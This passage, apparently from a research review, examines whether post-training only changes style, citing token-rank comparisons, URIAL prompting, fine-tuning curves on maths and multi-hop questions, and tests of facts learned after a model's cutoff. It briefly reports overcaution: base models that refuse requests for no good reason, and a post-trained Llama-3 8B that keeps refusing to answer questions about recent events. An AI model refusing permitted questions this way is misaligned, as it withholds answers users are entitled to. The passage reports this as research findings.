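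Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, tested how much a few tokens can change. They first repeated the base-rank comparison with larger or different models (Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B) on maths problems, exam questions and open-ended requests. They again treated positions with a base rank below third place as affected by alignment. The base models tended to be uncertain at these positions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B had different top tokens over 90% of the time when the base model gave no token a probability above 10%.

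They then used this uncertainty to combine a large base model with a small aligned one. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold (40% for Llama-2). The small model supplies the next word, and the base model continues from there. The small model writes only about 10% of the tokens. In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the model must work out how many are not. Llama-2-70B alone answers 21 without showing any work. When the small model inserts a friendly opening and later "So, let's", the base model works through the problem and gets the correct answer, 17.

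On GSM8K as a whole, the base model's score rose from 10.0% to 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of Llama-2-70B-Chat. The small helper, Llama-2-7B-Chat, scored 25.5% alone. Gemma-2-27B improved even more, from 6.7% to 74.6%, but stayed well below the 85.4% of its aligned version. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B and its small helper scored 6.7% and 4.7% separately and 86.0% together.

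These results support the view that post-training brings out existing abilities, because the combination did much better than the small aligned model, and the extra ability can only have come from the base model. They also show that changing a tenth of the tokens can decide whether an answer is right. Some of the inserted words may not be stylistic, because any uncertainty triggers the procedure, including uncertainty about the next step of a calculation, so some of the small model's mathematical ability may have contributed to the answers.

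Changing a token does not always change the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment that forced Gemma4-31B to begin its GSM8K solutions with different tokens. The base model solved 70% of the problems when it began with its most probable token and 55% when it began with its twentieth most probable. The instruction-tuned version gave nearly all its probability to one opening token, but its accuracy stayed almost the same when it had to use another. For this model and these easy problems, post-training concentrated probability on one opening token and made accuracy depend less on which token was used. The first token's rank under the base model would not capture either change well.

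### Different probabilities behind the same rank

In the example about Australia, both models rank "Canberra" first, so the position is unshifted. Suppose the base model gives "Canberra" 45% and "Sydney" 40%, while the aligned model gives "Canberra" 99%. With greedy decoding, both models name the right city, but if the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the base model is wrong more than half the time. Post-training has made an unreliable answer reliable, but the base rank does not measure this change.

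Such differences multiply over an answer. Suppose both models have the same first choice at ten positions in a row, so that all ten are unshifted, but the base model gives it a probability of 50% each time and the aligned model 95%. Under sampling, the aligned model writes this exact sequence about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$) and the base model about 0.1% of the time ($0.5^{10}$).

Lin and colleagues also report KL divergence and the base model's probability for each token, which do capture such changes, but their main percentages use ranks alone. A rank can mislead in the other direction too. In an answer about the creators of Superman, the chat model called them "American comic book artists and writers". At the word "artists", the two models had these probabilities:

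| Next token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| a token beginning "cre" | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The base rank of "artists" is 3, so the position counts as marginal. If the chat model had given "writers" a slightly higher probability, it would have written that word, and the position would have been unshifted. Either way, the reader learns almost the same thing about Superman's creators.

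The cut-off at third place has a similar weakness, because a token's rank can be a poor guide to its probability. Lin and colleagues say that a token in second or third place is still likely to be sampled from the base model, but if the first choice has 99.9%, the others have almost no chance. When many tokens are about equally probable, even a token in tenth place may be nearly as likely as the first. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, the base version of OLMo-2-7B chose from a range of 30 numbers and gave its top choice 4.5%, while a perfectly even choice would give every number 3.3%.

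The same study compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and in all 15 pairs the tuned model spread its probability less evenly. One base model's most likely number was 17, at 17.8%. Its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and 17 almost none. Picking a number is an artificial test with no right answer, but *LLM Probability Concentration* reports the same tendency in longer texts. Base models often had about two to five times as many plausible next tokens as aligned ones, and nearly ten times as many as strongly aligned models at the beginning of an answer. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues' aligned model kept giving similar answers. Post-training can make a model's output much less varied while leaving many of its top-ranked tokens unchanged.

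On some tasks, though, ranks leave out less information because the base model usually has a clear favourite. In Fei and colleagues' plot of the base model's certainty, its first choice had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions. These included more than 80% of all shifted positions, so the shifted share cannot have been higher than about 14%. Lin and colleagues' 5 to 8% is within this limit, but so is a share nearly twice as high.

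### Newer models and other kinds of training

Nobody seems to have published the same three-way split for a base model from 2025 or 2026 and its chat version, so it is unknown whether the 77.7% and 92.2% still hold. Later work confirms the general pattern more than the numbers. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also finds that disagreement between base and instruction-tuned models falls over the course of the answer and then stays low, and attributes this to the growing context. The experiment with Gemma4-31B shows that the first token still changes strongly in a recent model.

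Newer pairs of base and aligned models may agree on more tokens because base models such as Olmo 3 already see assistant-like text in midtraining. The share of shifted tokens could therefore fall even if models need just as much training to become assistants. Heavier post-training could instead raise the share.

The evidence on preference tuning is also incomplete. Among Lin and colleagues' three pairs, only Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with RLHF, while Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct had only supervised training. Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat share a base model, and their similar shares suggest that adding RLHF does not change many more first choices. But they also differ in their supervised training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

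*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that introduced shallow safety alignment, examines preference tuning on its own. It compares a model trained by DPO with the reference model it started from and finds that the differences are largest in the early tokens and then decline. Preference tuning normally starts from a model that can already chat, so these differences are in addition to any changes from instruction tuning. The paper does not report the shares of unshifted, marginal and shifted tokens.

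The preference data may contribute to this pattern. When Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut every response in one dataset to its first 40%, a reward model trained on the shortened pairs chose the better response 76.4% of the time on a standard test, compared with 75.9% after training on full responses. With only the first quarter, its accuracy was still 69.9%. If the opening is usually enough to tell which response people prefer, training is less likely to change what comes later. The researchers warn, however, that using shortened data may improve scores while moving models further from what people value.

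Other researchers have applied the base-rank method to training with different aims. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used it on instruction-tuned models that then received supervised training on reasoning problems. *ADEPT* (2025) used it for continual pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on more text, usually to add knowledge of a particular field. It measured the changes on MMLU questions and compared ordinary continual pretraining of the full model with its own method, which changes the model more selectively.

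| Training between the two models | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training of Llama-2-7B (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised training on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Full continual pretraining, first comparison (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Full continual pretraining, second comparison (*ADEPT*) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

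These experiments use different models and test questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. *The Imitation Game* and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) find that reinforcement learning on checkable problems generally shifts fewer tokens than supervised training does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also finds that such reinforcement learning leaves most positions nearly unchanged.

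The rows on continual pretraining pose the biggest problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Developers use this training to teach models new material, yet it shifted only 5.6% and 4.4% of tokens, compared with 7.8% for chat training. General exam questions may not have required much of the new material, and a test in the new field might have produced more shifts. Even so, almost any further training of a competent model would be expected to shift few tokens, because most tokens in most answers are easy to predict. What the model has learned may be visible at only a few positions, such as the name of a drug or the result of a calculation. To find out whether post-training taught the model something new, researchers must check whether the base model can get those positions right without the aligned model's help.

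## Making a base model an assistant by prompting alone

Lin and colleagues made this check for whole answers by giving a base model a fixed prompt, instead of the aligned model's words, and letting it write each answer itself. They call the method URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". The weights stay the same and every question gets the same prompt, so what the model knows about a user's topic must come from pretraining.

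Prompting a base model is a more direct test than LIMA's thousand training examples of whether post-training teaches anything new, although a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor.

### The URIAL prompt

The prompt has 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. Later work counts such prompts as short programs. The prompt first introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. Instructions adapted from Llama-2-Chat's then tell the assistant to be helpful and honest, to write well-structured and engaging answers, and to leave out anything false or harmful.

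Three example questions with answers follow. The first user wants to know the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The second asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights, and the third asks for common types of renewable energy.

"Restyled" refers to the answers. A plain answer to the third question would be "Solar energy, wind energy" and so on, while the URIAL version opens with a greeting and gives a numbered list that explains each item. In the answer about torture, the assistant declines, sympathises with the user and suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities. The new question comes last in the prompt, and the base model continues with an answer.

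### URIAL's scores

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on the same 1,000 prompts as in their token comparison. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to the harmful ones on safety. The overall score is the average of the six grades. People who compared pairs of answers agreed with the GPT judges 87.8% of the time.

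| Base model | Question only | Plain examples | URIAL, three examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 3.18 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | not reported | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their official tuned versions. Llama-2-7B scored lower, almost entirely because of its safety score. On the other five aspects, it averaged 4.34, compared with 4.36 for the chat version.

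Another prompt used different examples for each question, chosen from 800,000 question-answer pairs for their similarity to the user's question. Llama-2-7B scored 3.72 with this prompt. URIAL's three fixed examples with the right style worked better than examples matched by topic, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But URIAL also includes instructions and a sample refusal, and about half of its lead disappears if safety scores are left out.

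Some of the grades measure the same qualities the examples demonstrate, such as an engaging tone and a clear layout. Llama-2-7B's factuality grade also rose, from 3.14 when prompted with only the question to 4.16 with URIAL. This may be a real improvement, or a confident style may have misled GPT-4, as in Gudibande and colleagues' study.

URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 with three examples and to 4.97 with eight, almost the chat version's level. The five extra examples covered maths, coding, poetry, a procedure and another safety question. Adding them slightly lowered every other score.

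Llama-2-70B's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with only the instructions and the renewable energy example, so it did not need an example of a refusal. A base model can therefore refuse harmful requests if it is prompted to. The harmful prompts came from existing datasets, so the scores do not measure how well URIAL would work against a user who adapts to its refusals.

Lin and colleagues say that tuning, rather than URIAL alone, may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In their results, the open models were weaker than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL.

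"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" also suggests that tuning may make a model forget. Mistral-7B prompted with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not. This is only one example, but if the suggestion is right, post-training hid knowledge that a prompt can still bring out.

### Larger gaps on an established benchmark

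Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with tuned models on MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include coding, maths and reasoning. GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Only 8% of the prompts in the original URIAL test came from MT-Bench.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
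|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned model on the first answer in only two of the nine pairs they compared, those for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points and the URIAL score by only 0.10. Better post-training may account for much of the progress between the two generations. The newer base model may also be much more capable in ways that URIAL fails to bring out.

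Follow-up questions were harder for URIAL in every pair. Lin and colleagues had said that URIAL can handle longer conversations, but their only evidence was a case study. Zhao and colleagues suspected that URIAL struggled because none of its three examples included a follow-up. When they added one to each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and the best mixture of examples they tried reached 6.71. A gap of a full point remained, but the improvement resembles LIMA's after training on 30 dialogues.

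### More examples in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt would close the gap. They drew random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality question-answer pairs generated by a GPT-4 model, and put up to 50 in the prompt for Mistral-7B v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B. First-answer scores improved but levelled off by about 30 examples, while follow-up scores kept falling, eventually below those of the base model without examples.

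Choosing the examples well helped more than adding many. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. Because they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, some of this gain may not carry over to other questions. Even so, a single example closed half of the gap, so URIAL's original score clearly underestimated what the base model could do.

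They also fine-tuned the base models on the same examples they used in prompts. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-answer scores up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning continued to improve. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match it. The fine-tuned models did better on follow-ups, though their training examples included none. The two methods are therefore not interchangeable. A base model can also be capable of more than its score shows when longer prompts stop improving it.

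### Decoding settings

Decoding settings also turned out to matter. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and zero means greedy decoding. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. URIAL's code uses a temperature of zero and a penalty of 1.15, while MT-Bench by default varies the temperature by topic and applies no penalty.

Zhao and colleagues found that, with URIAL's decoding settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Most of the performance that had seemed to come from the prompt was therefore present without it. The tuned version performed about equally well under all the settings they tried, but the base model's performance depended heavily on the settings, especially temperature. Base ranks don't reflect this kind of change, as the Canberra example showed.

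Decoding cannot explain all of URIAL's success, though. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero throughout, and Llama-2-7B still scored only 2.90 without examples. They did not report a score without examples for Mistral-7B, so we cannot tell from their results how much the prompt helped that model.

### Answers without questions, and training on one task

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed either the questions or the answers from the three URIAL examples. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.94 without the questions, compared with 6.99 for the full examples. It scored 5.90 without the answers, which was lower than with no examples at all. The examples apparently help by showing what a good answer looks like, even when the question it belongs to is missing.

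Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found much the same in training. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA's answers with the questions deleted. They compared each with the same base model tuned on both the questions and answers, using an automatic judge that corrects for response length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

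| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on LIMA's answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not tested |

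The answers alone were nearly enough. Some answers begin by restating their questions, which could have revealed the questions, but removing most of these restatements left OLMo-7B's win rate almost unchanged.

Another test suggests why the questions were unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues gave each model a question and two good answers, one to that question and one to a different question. The base Llama-2-7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

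The results from narrow training sets complicate the idea that tuning teaches a model what good answers look like, although the earlier results fit it. A model tuned only on poems still answered ordinary questions in prose, and one tuned on recipes explained the names of US states in a list that began with a hyphen, like its recipes. The maths model often ended unrelated answers with the marker that precedes numerical results in its training data. Only the chess model nearly always kept to its training format.

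The training data did not contain the format of a helpful answer, so these models did not learn it there. Training on almost any kind of response seems to have shifted them from continuing the question towards answering it. This fits the hypothesis's claim that the ability comes from pretraining, but not its claim that post-training teaches the right format.

The three rules involve no training at all. At every position, they give each token $w$ a probability $P_{\text{rules}}$, which the software multiplies by the base model's probability given the context $x$:

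$$P(w \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 60% and "Kickball" 40%, and the rules give "I" a tenth of the weight of "Kickball". The products are then in the ratio 0.06 to 0.40, so the final probability of "Kickball" is about 87%.

One rule steadily raises the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer. Another penalises tokens already in the answer, much like URIAL's repetition penalty. The third raises or lowers the probabilities of the same 15 tokens at every position, for example making "I" and "We" less likely. Removing the first rule cut the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%, and removing either of the others also lowered it.

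Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, while the other 5% are very hard to find. The small share of shifted tokens found by Lin and colleagues therefore does not show that the shifts are simple. The rules are better evidence that they are, because they work without any understanding of the question. But the rules only produce a basic assistant, which loses about three times out of four to a lightly tuned model with 7 billion weights. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of its three sample answers in the paper really good.

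### Recovering the aligned model's own answers

Two models can get similar grades and still give different answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested whether a prompted base model could reproduce its aligned version's answers. It used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as base models, with 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA.

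They first looked at what the aligned model leaves out. Llama-2-7B mostly answered the controversial questions with a yes or a no, while the chat version more often presented both sides. Content that appeared in a base model's answer but not in the chat answer was usually unhelpful. A single aligned answer may therefore cover the content of several base answers, which could explain some of the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues measured.

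Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems they shared by the number that appeared in either answer. Two answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to the same LIMA question scored 0.34 on average. With the best prompt, the base model's closest answer to a chat answer scored 0.33. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31. Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods do not extend what a base model can already say as an assistant.

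Two features of the experiment make the match look closer than it is. The best prompt included a summary of the chat model's answer to the question, so the base model did not have to come up with the content. The base model's figure also comes from the closest of five attempts, while the chat model's is an average. Lake and colleagues argue that a model has an ability if a prompt can "consistently" evoke it, which is a stricter standard than the best of five. The results show that a base model can write an answer much like the aligned one when given a summary of it, but not that it would produce the same content without one.

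### Assistant text in pretraining data

Some newer base models hardly need a prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of its test questions without a template. Base models from the Llama and DeepSeek families did better with a template that marked the user's and the assistant's turns. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes strong instruction following in Qwen2.5 "even as base models".

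Assistant-like text in the pretraining data is a likely reason that prompting alone can make a base model act like an assistant. Some developers include such text on purpose, as with Olmo 3, and *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) describes adding artificial question-answer pairs to ordinary pretraining text. It can also be included by accident, because people post chatbot answers online. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out such text in the training data of recent base models like Llama and Mistral, and treats an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as relatively free of it.

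The problem may already affect the experiments with Llama-2. Lin and colleagues say their base models had not been tuned on instruction data, but Hewitt and colleagues saw no guarantee that this was true of Llama-2. Hewitt's team had lowered the probability of "I" and "We" partly because base models used these words to refuse requests for no good reason. The models could have learned this from chatbot transcripts, although people online decline requests too.

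OLMo-7B was included because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining. Its results were similar, so deliberate instruction data is unlikely to explain the findings, but the web text could still have contained chatbot answers.

If a base model was trained on many assistant dialogues, a successful prompt still shows that it can act as an assistant before post-training, but not that it learned how from ordinary text. The model would then have needed far more assistant data than the three examples in the prompt.

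Assistant text in pretraining should make a base model easier to prompt, so it cannot easily explain why URIAL falls further behind with Llama 3 and 3.1. To isolate the effect of this text, researchers could pretrain two models on the same data, with assistant dialogues removed from one copy, and give both models the URIAL prompt.

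## Fine-tuning with more data: tests on maths, code and new facts

A good prompt can make a base model chat, but Lin and colleagues thought that maths and coding might still require tuning. Problems in these fields have right answers, so researchers can measure progress without asking a judge which response is better. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of such problems. They found that scores kept rising well past the thousand examples used to train LIMA, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

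### Three claims and four tasks

Raghavendra and colleagues draw three claims from the LIMA paper: a model learns its knowledge entirely during pretraining, a small number of examples can saturate its performance on a given task, and post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities.

The first two claims are stronger than the original hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" during pretraining. Their corollary was that a few examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, which does not mean that more examples would be useless.

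| Task | Test | Training data | Examples available |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | GSM8K | GSM8K's training problems | 7,500 |
| Questions that need two facts | SubQA | Other SubQA questions | 2,700 |
| Programming | HumanEval+ | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval | Conifer | 5,000 |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval | Dolly | 15,000 |

One SubQA question asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model has to identify her as Shirley Temple and then work out that she was Chief of Protocol. (The sample training answer in the paper's appendix has "Chief of Staff", so the data may contain errors.) For both maths and SubQA, the training answers split the problem into smaller questions, answer each one and then give the final result.

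The researchers used Llama-3 (8B and 70B), Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the smaller models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or up to the size of the dataset if it was smaller, starting from the base model each time. They did fewer training runs with the 70B models because of the cost. The test prompts contained no worked examples.

### The power law

On every task, the scores roughly followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, or with the constant written out:

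$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of correct answers, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula gives

$$19.47 \times 1000^{1/7.66} \approx 48.0,$$

which is close to the measured 46.5%. It gives 35.5% for 100 examples and 62.4% for all 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. Even 7,500 examples were probably not the limit for this model. Meta's own post-trained version scores about 75% with eight worked examples in the prompt, according to *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

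The formula can only hold over a limited range, because it predicts a score of zero without training and more than 100% after about 280,000 examples. Maths was tested at only five training sizes, so other curves that flatten gradually might fit just as well.

The fits also differ a lot between tasks, and maths gives the strongest support for the critique. For Llama-3 8B on programming, $b$ is 23.43, so a hundred times as much data raises the fitted score only from 33% to 40%. A supporter of the hypothesis could reasonably call that close to saturation.

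Better base models scored higher with every amount of fine-tuning data. According to the fitted curves, Llama-3 70B does as well on GSM8K after 100 examples as the 8B model does after more than 2,000. This agrees with the hypothesis that pretraining matters most. Raghavendra and colleagues also stress that pretraining prepares a model to learn from later training.

### Higher win rates for less accurate answers

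To compare chat-style tuning with training on the task itself, the researchers tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K or SubQA. They scored the answers for accuracy and used the judging prompt from the LIMA paper to ask OpenAI's GPT-4o which of the two answers was better.

| Test | Accuracy after LIMA | Accuracy after task examples | GPT-4o prefers LIMA version | GPT-4o prefers task version | Neither |
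|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

The model tuned on maths scored 31.8 percentage points higher on GSM8K than the LIMA version, so it must have been right where the LIMA version was wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. Yet GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the maths version's answer on only 0.24%. On almost a third of the test, it therefore preferred a wrong answer to a right one or rated the two equal. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the LIMA version's chatbot-style answers. On SubQA, however, the judge favoured the more accurate model, so win rates are not misleading on every task.

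The accuracy gap may partly reflect practice with the test's layout, which only the task-tuned models had, as in Gudibande and colleagues' test with short factual answers. Even so, the maths result is a serious problem for LIMA's evidence, because a high win rate in chat cannot show that a thousand examples are enough for maths.

Lambert describes the same conflict in commercial and open models. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO improved its first models' results in human preference tests but lowered their benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team chose a version of its model with better maths, coding and reasoning scores over the versions that did best when a language model was the judge.

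### Format errors and reasoning errors

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined what the models learned from the extra examples. They collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 8B and 70B gave before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. They used GPT-4o to check each answer for mistakes in format and reasoning, and maths answers for mistakes in arithmetic too. An answer could contain more than one kind of mistake.

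Format errors were mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. For the 8B model, total mistakes correlated closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for SubQA) and less closely with format errors (0.93 and 0.83).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They cover only four versions of the model per task, and two counts that both fall will usually correlate strongly. Besides, a wrong answer in the right format must contain some other mistake, so reasoning or arithmetic errors had to fall as the models improved, whatever caused the improvement.

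The error counts show that the later gains on these two tasks were not gains in format, but they don't establish that the models learned to reason in a new way. A base model that can solve a problem but often takes a wrong step would also make fewer reasoning errors if tuning made the right steps more probable. The paper allows for this, saying that models may improve their reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively".

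### The base model with worked examples in its prompt

If a few worked examples in the prompt raise the base model's score as much as fine-tuning does, the gain from fine-tuning may be elicitation. Raghavendra and colleagues left such examples out to isolate the effect of training, so their results don't show whether the examples would have worked as well as fine-tuning.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) gives GSM8K scores for three of the same base models with a standard prompt, which for this benchmark normally includes a few worked solutions. The other two columns in this table are calculated from Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curves.

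| Base model | Standard prompt, no tuning | Fit at 1,000 examples | Fit at 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 23.6% | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 60.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7% | 68.7% | 85.8% |

Fine-tuning Llama-3-70B on a thousand examples did worse than prompting it, and fine-tuning on the full training set did only about four points better. Nearly all of this model's improvement could therefore be elicitation. Elicitation is a harder explanation to support for the Llama-2 models, which ended up 13 and 26 points above their prompted scores. Some of this gap could be due to the prompt, since Zhao and colleagues found that better examples in a prompt can bring out much more. The 81.5% may also be too high, since it comes from a curve based on few training runs.

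The comparison is less exact because the test settings differed. The fine-tuned models answered with some randomness and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which might hurt in calculations that have to repeat the same numbers. Fine-tuning could therefore be better than the table suggests.

A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Fei and colleagues had measured 10.0% for Llama-2-70B, compared with 55.2% here. Anyone who treated the lower figure as the base model's ability would credit fine-tuning with about 45 points that a prompt can also provide.

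A newer base model might also have seen the test problems in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their tuned versions of Llama-3 8B on GSM1k, a private benchmark of similar problems, and found that scores rose similarly with more training data. Leaked test answers are therefore unlikely to explain the curve.

### How much the hypothesis promised

The rising curves contradict the claim that a few examples saturate performance on every task, but Zhou and colleagues never explicitly made that claim. They tested a general assistant and reported a plateau in helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT. A supporter of the hypothesis can argue that 100 examples "sufficiently" tuned Llama-3 for maths, because the model then used the right format, and that the later gains are a separate matter.

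But that defence weakens the hypothesis considerably. The hypothesis is about "knowledge and capabilities", and solving maths problems is a capability by any ordinary definition. If the hypothesis is only that models learn an answer's layout quickly, few critics would object. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a definition that requires a target score.

Lambert rejects the hypothesis on broader grounds. He writes that the LIMA paper gets "some important intuitions right but for the wrong reasons". He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on chat tests such as MT-Bench. But those gains do not always carry over to harder abilities, which he says is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA's data alone.

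Lambert argues partly that everyone should have learned from the successes of deep learning how much scaling up data matters. This is a general lesson rather than evidence about post-training, though the GSM8K curves support it. He also says that base models determine "the vast majority of the potential" of a final model, which is close to the view of Zhou and colleagues. He mainly disputes the idea that a little data is enough, and objects to the word "superficial".

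### News events after the training cutoff

Testing the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining requires facts the base model cannot have seen. Raghavendra and colleagues compiled Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3 8B. Each event has a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

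They compared the base model with a version tuned on SubQA questions, which contain no news from after the cutoff. They then introduced the events either by training each model on the direct questions, with a description of the event and the answer as the response, or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| Model | Question | Before | After training on the events | With the event in the prompt |
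|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base | Two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Tuned on SubQA | Direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Tuned on SubQA | Two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Fine-tuning clearly added information to the models. The direct questions are weak evidence of usable knowledge, because the models had trained on exactly those questions. The two-step questions were new, and the base model improved by 25 points on them. This refutes the claim that a model's knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining, but not Zhou and colleagues' claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which is about the effect of ordinary alignment training.

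Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model trained to reason is better at learning new facts, but their results for training on the events do not really support this. The SubQA model gained 28 points on two-step questions and the base model gained 25, a difference that means little with 100 questions. On direct questions, the SubQA model gained 49 points, less than the base model's 57. It finished higher mainly because it had started higher. The conclusion holds better when the event is in the prompt, where the SubQA model gained 44 points on two-step questions and the base model gained 22.

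In the "before" column, tuning on SubQA raised the direct score from 8% to 32% without teaching the model any of the events. It must have already been able to recall or guess some of the answers. Miley Cyrus's song "Flowers", for instance, came out in January 2023 and was a hit before the cutoff. So the test of new knowledge also partly measures elicitation.

The researchers also tried training the base model on the event descriptions alone, as in pretraining. After three passes, it answered 35% of the direct questions and 16% of the two-step ones, much worse than after training on questions and answers. They could not run the main test on Meta's post-trained Llama-3 8B because it kept refusing to answer questions about events after its cutoff, and their attempts to train it to stop refusing damaged the model.

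### New facts and false answers

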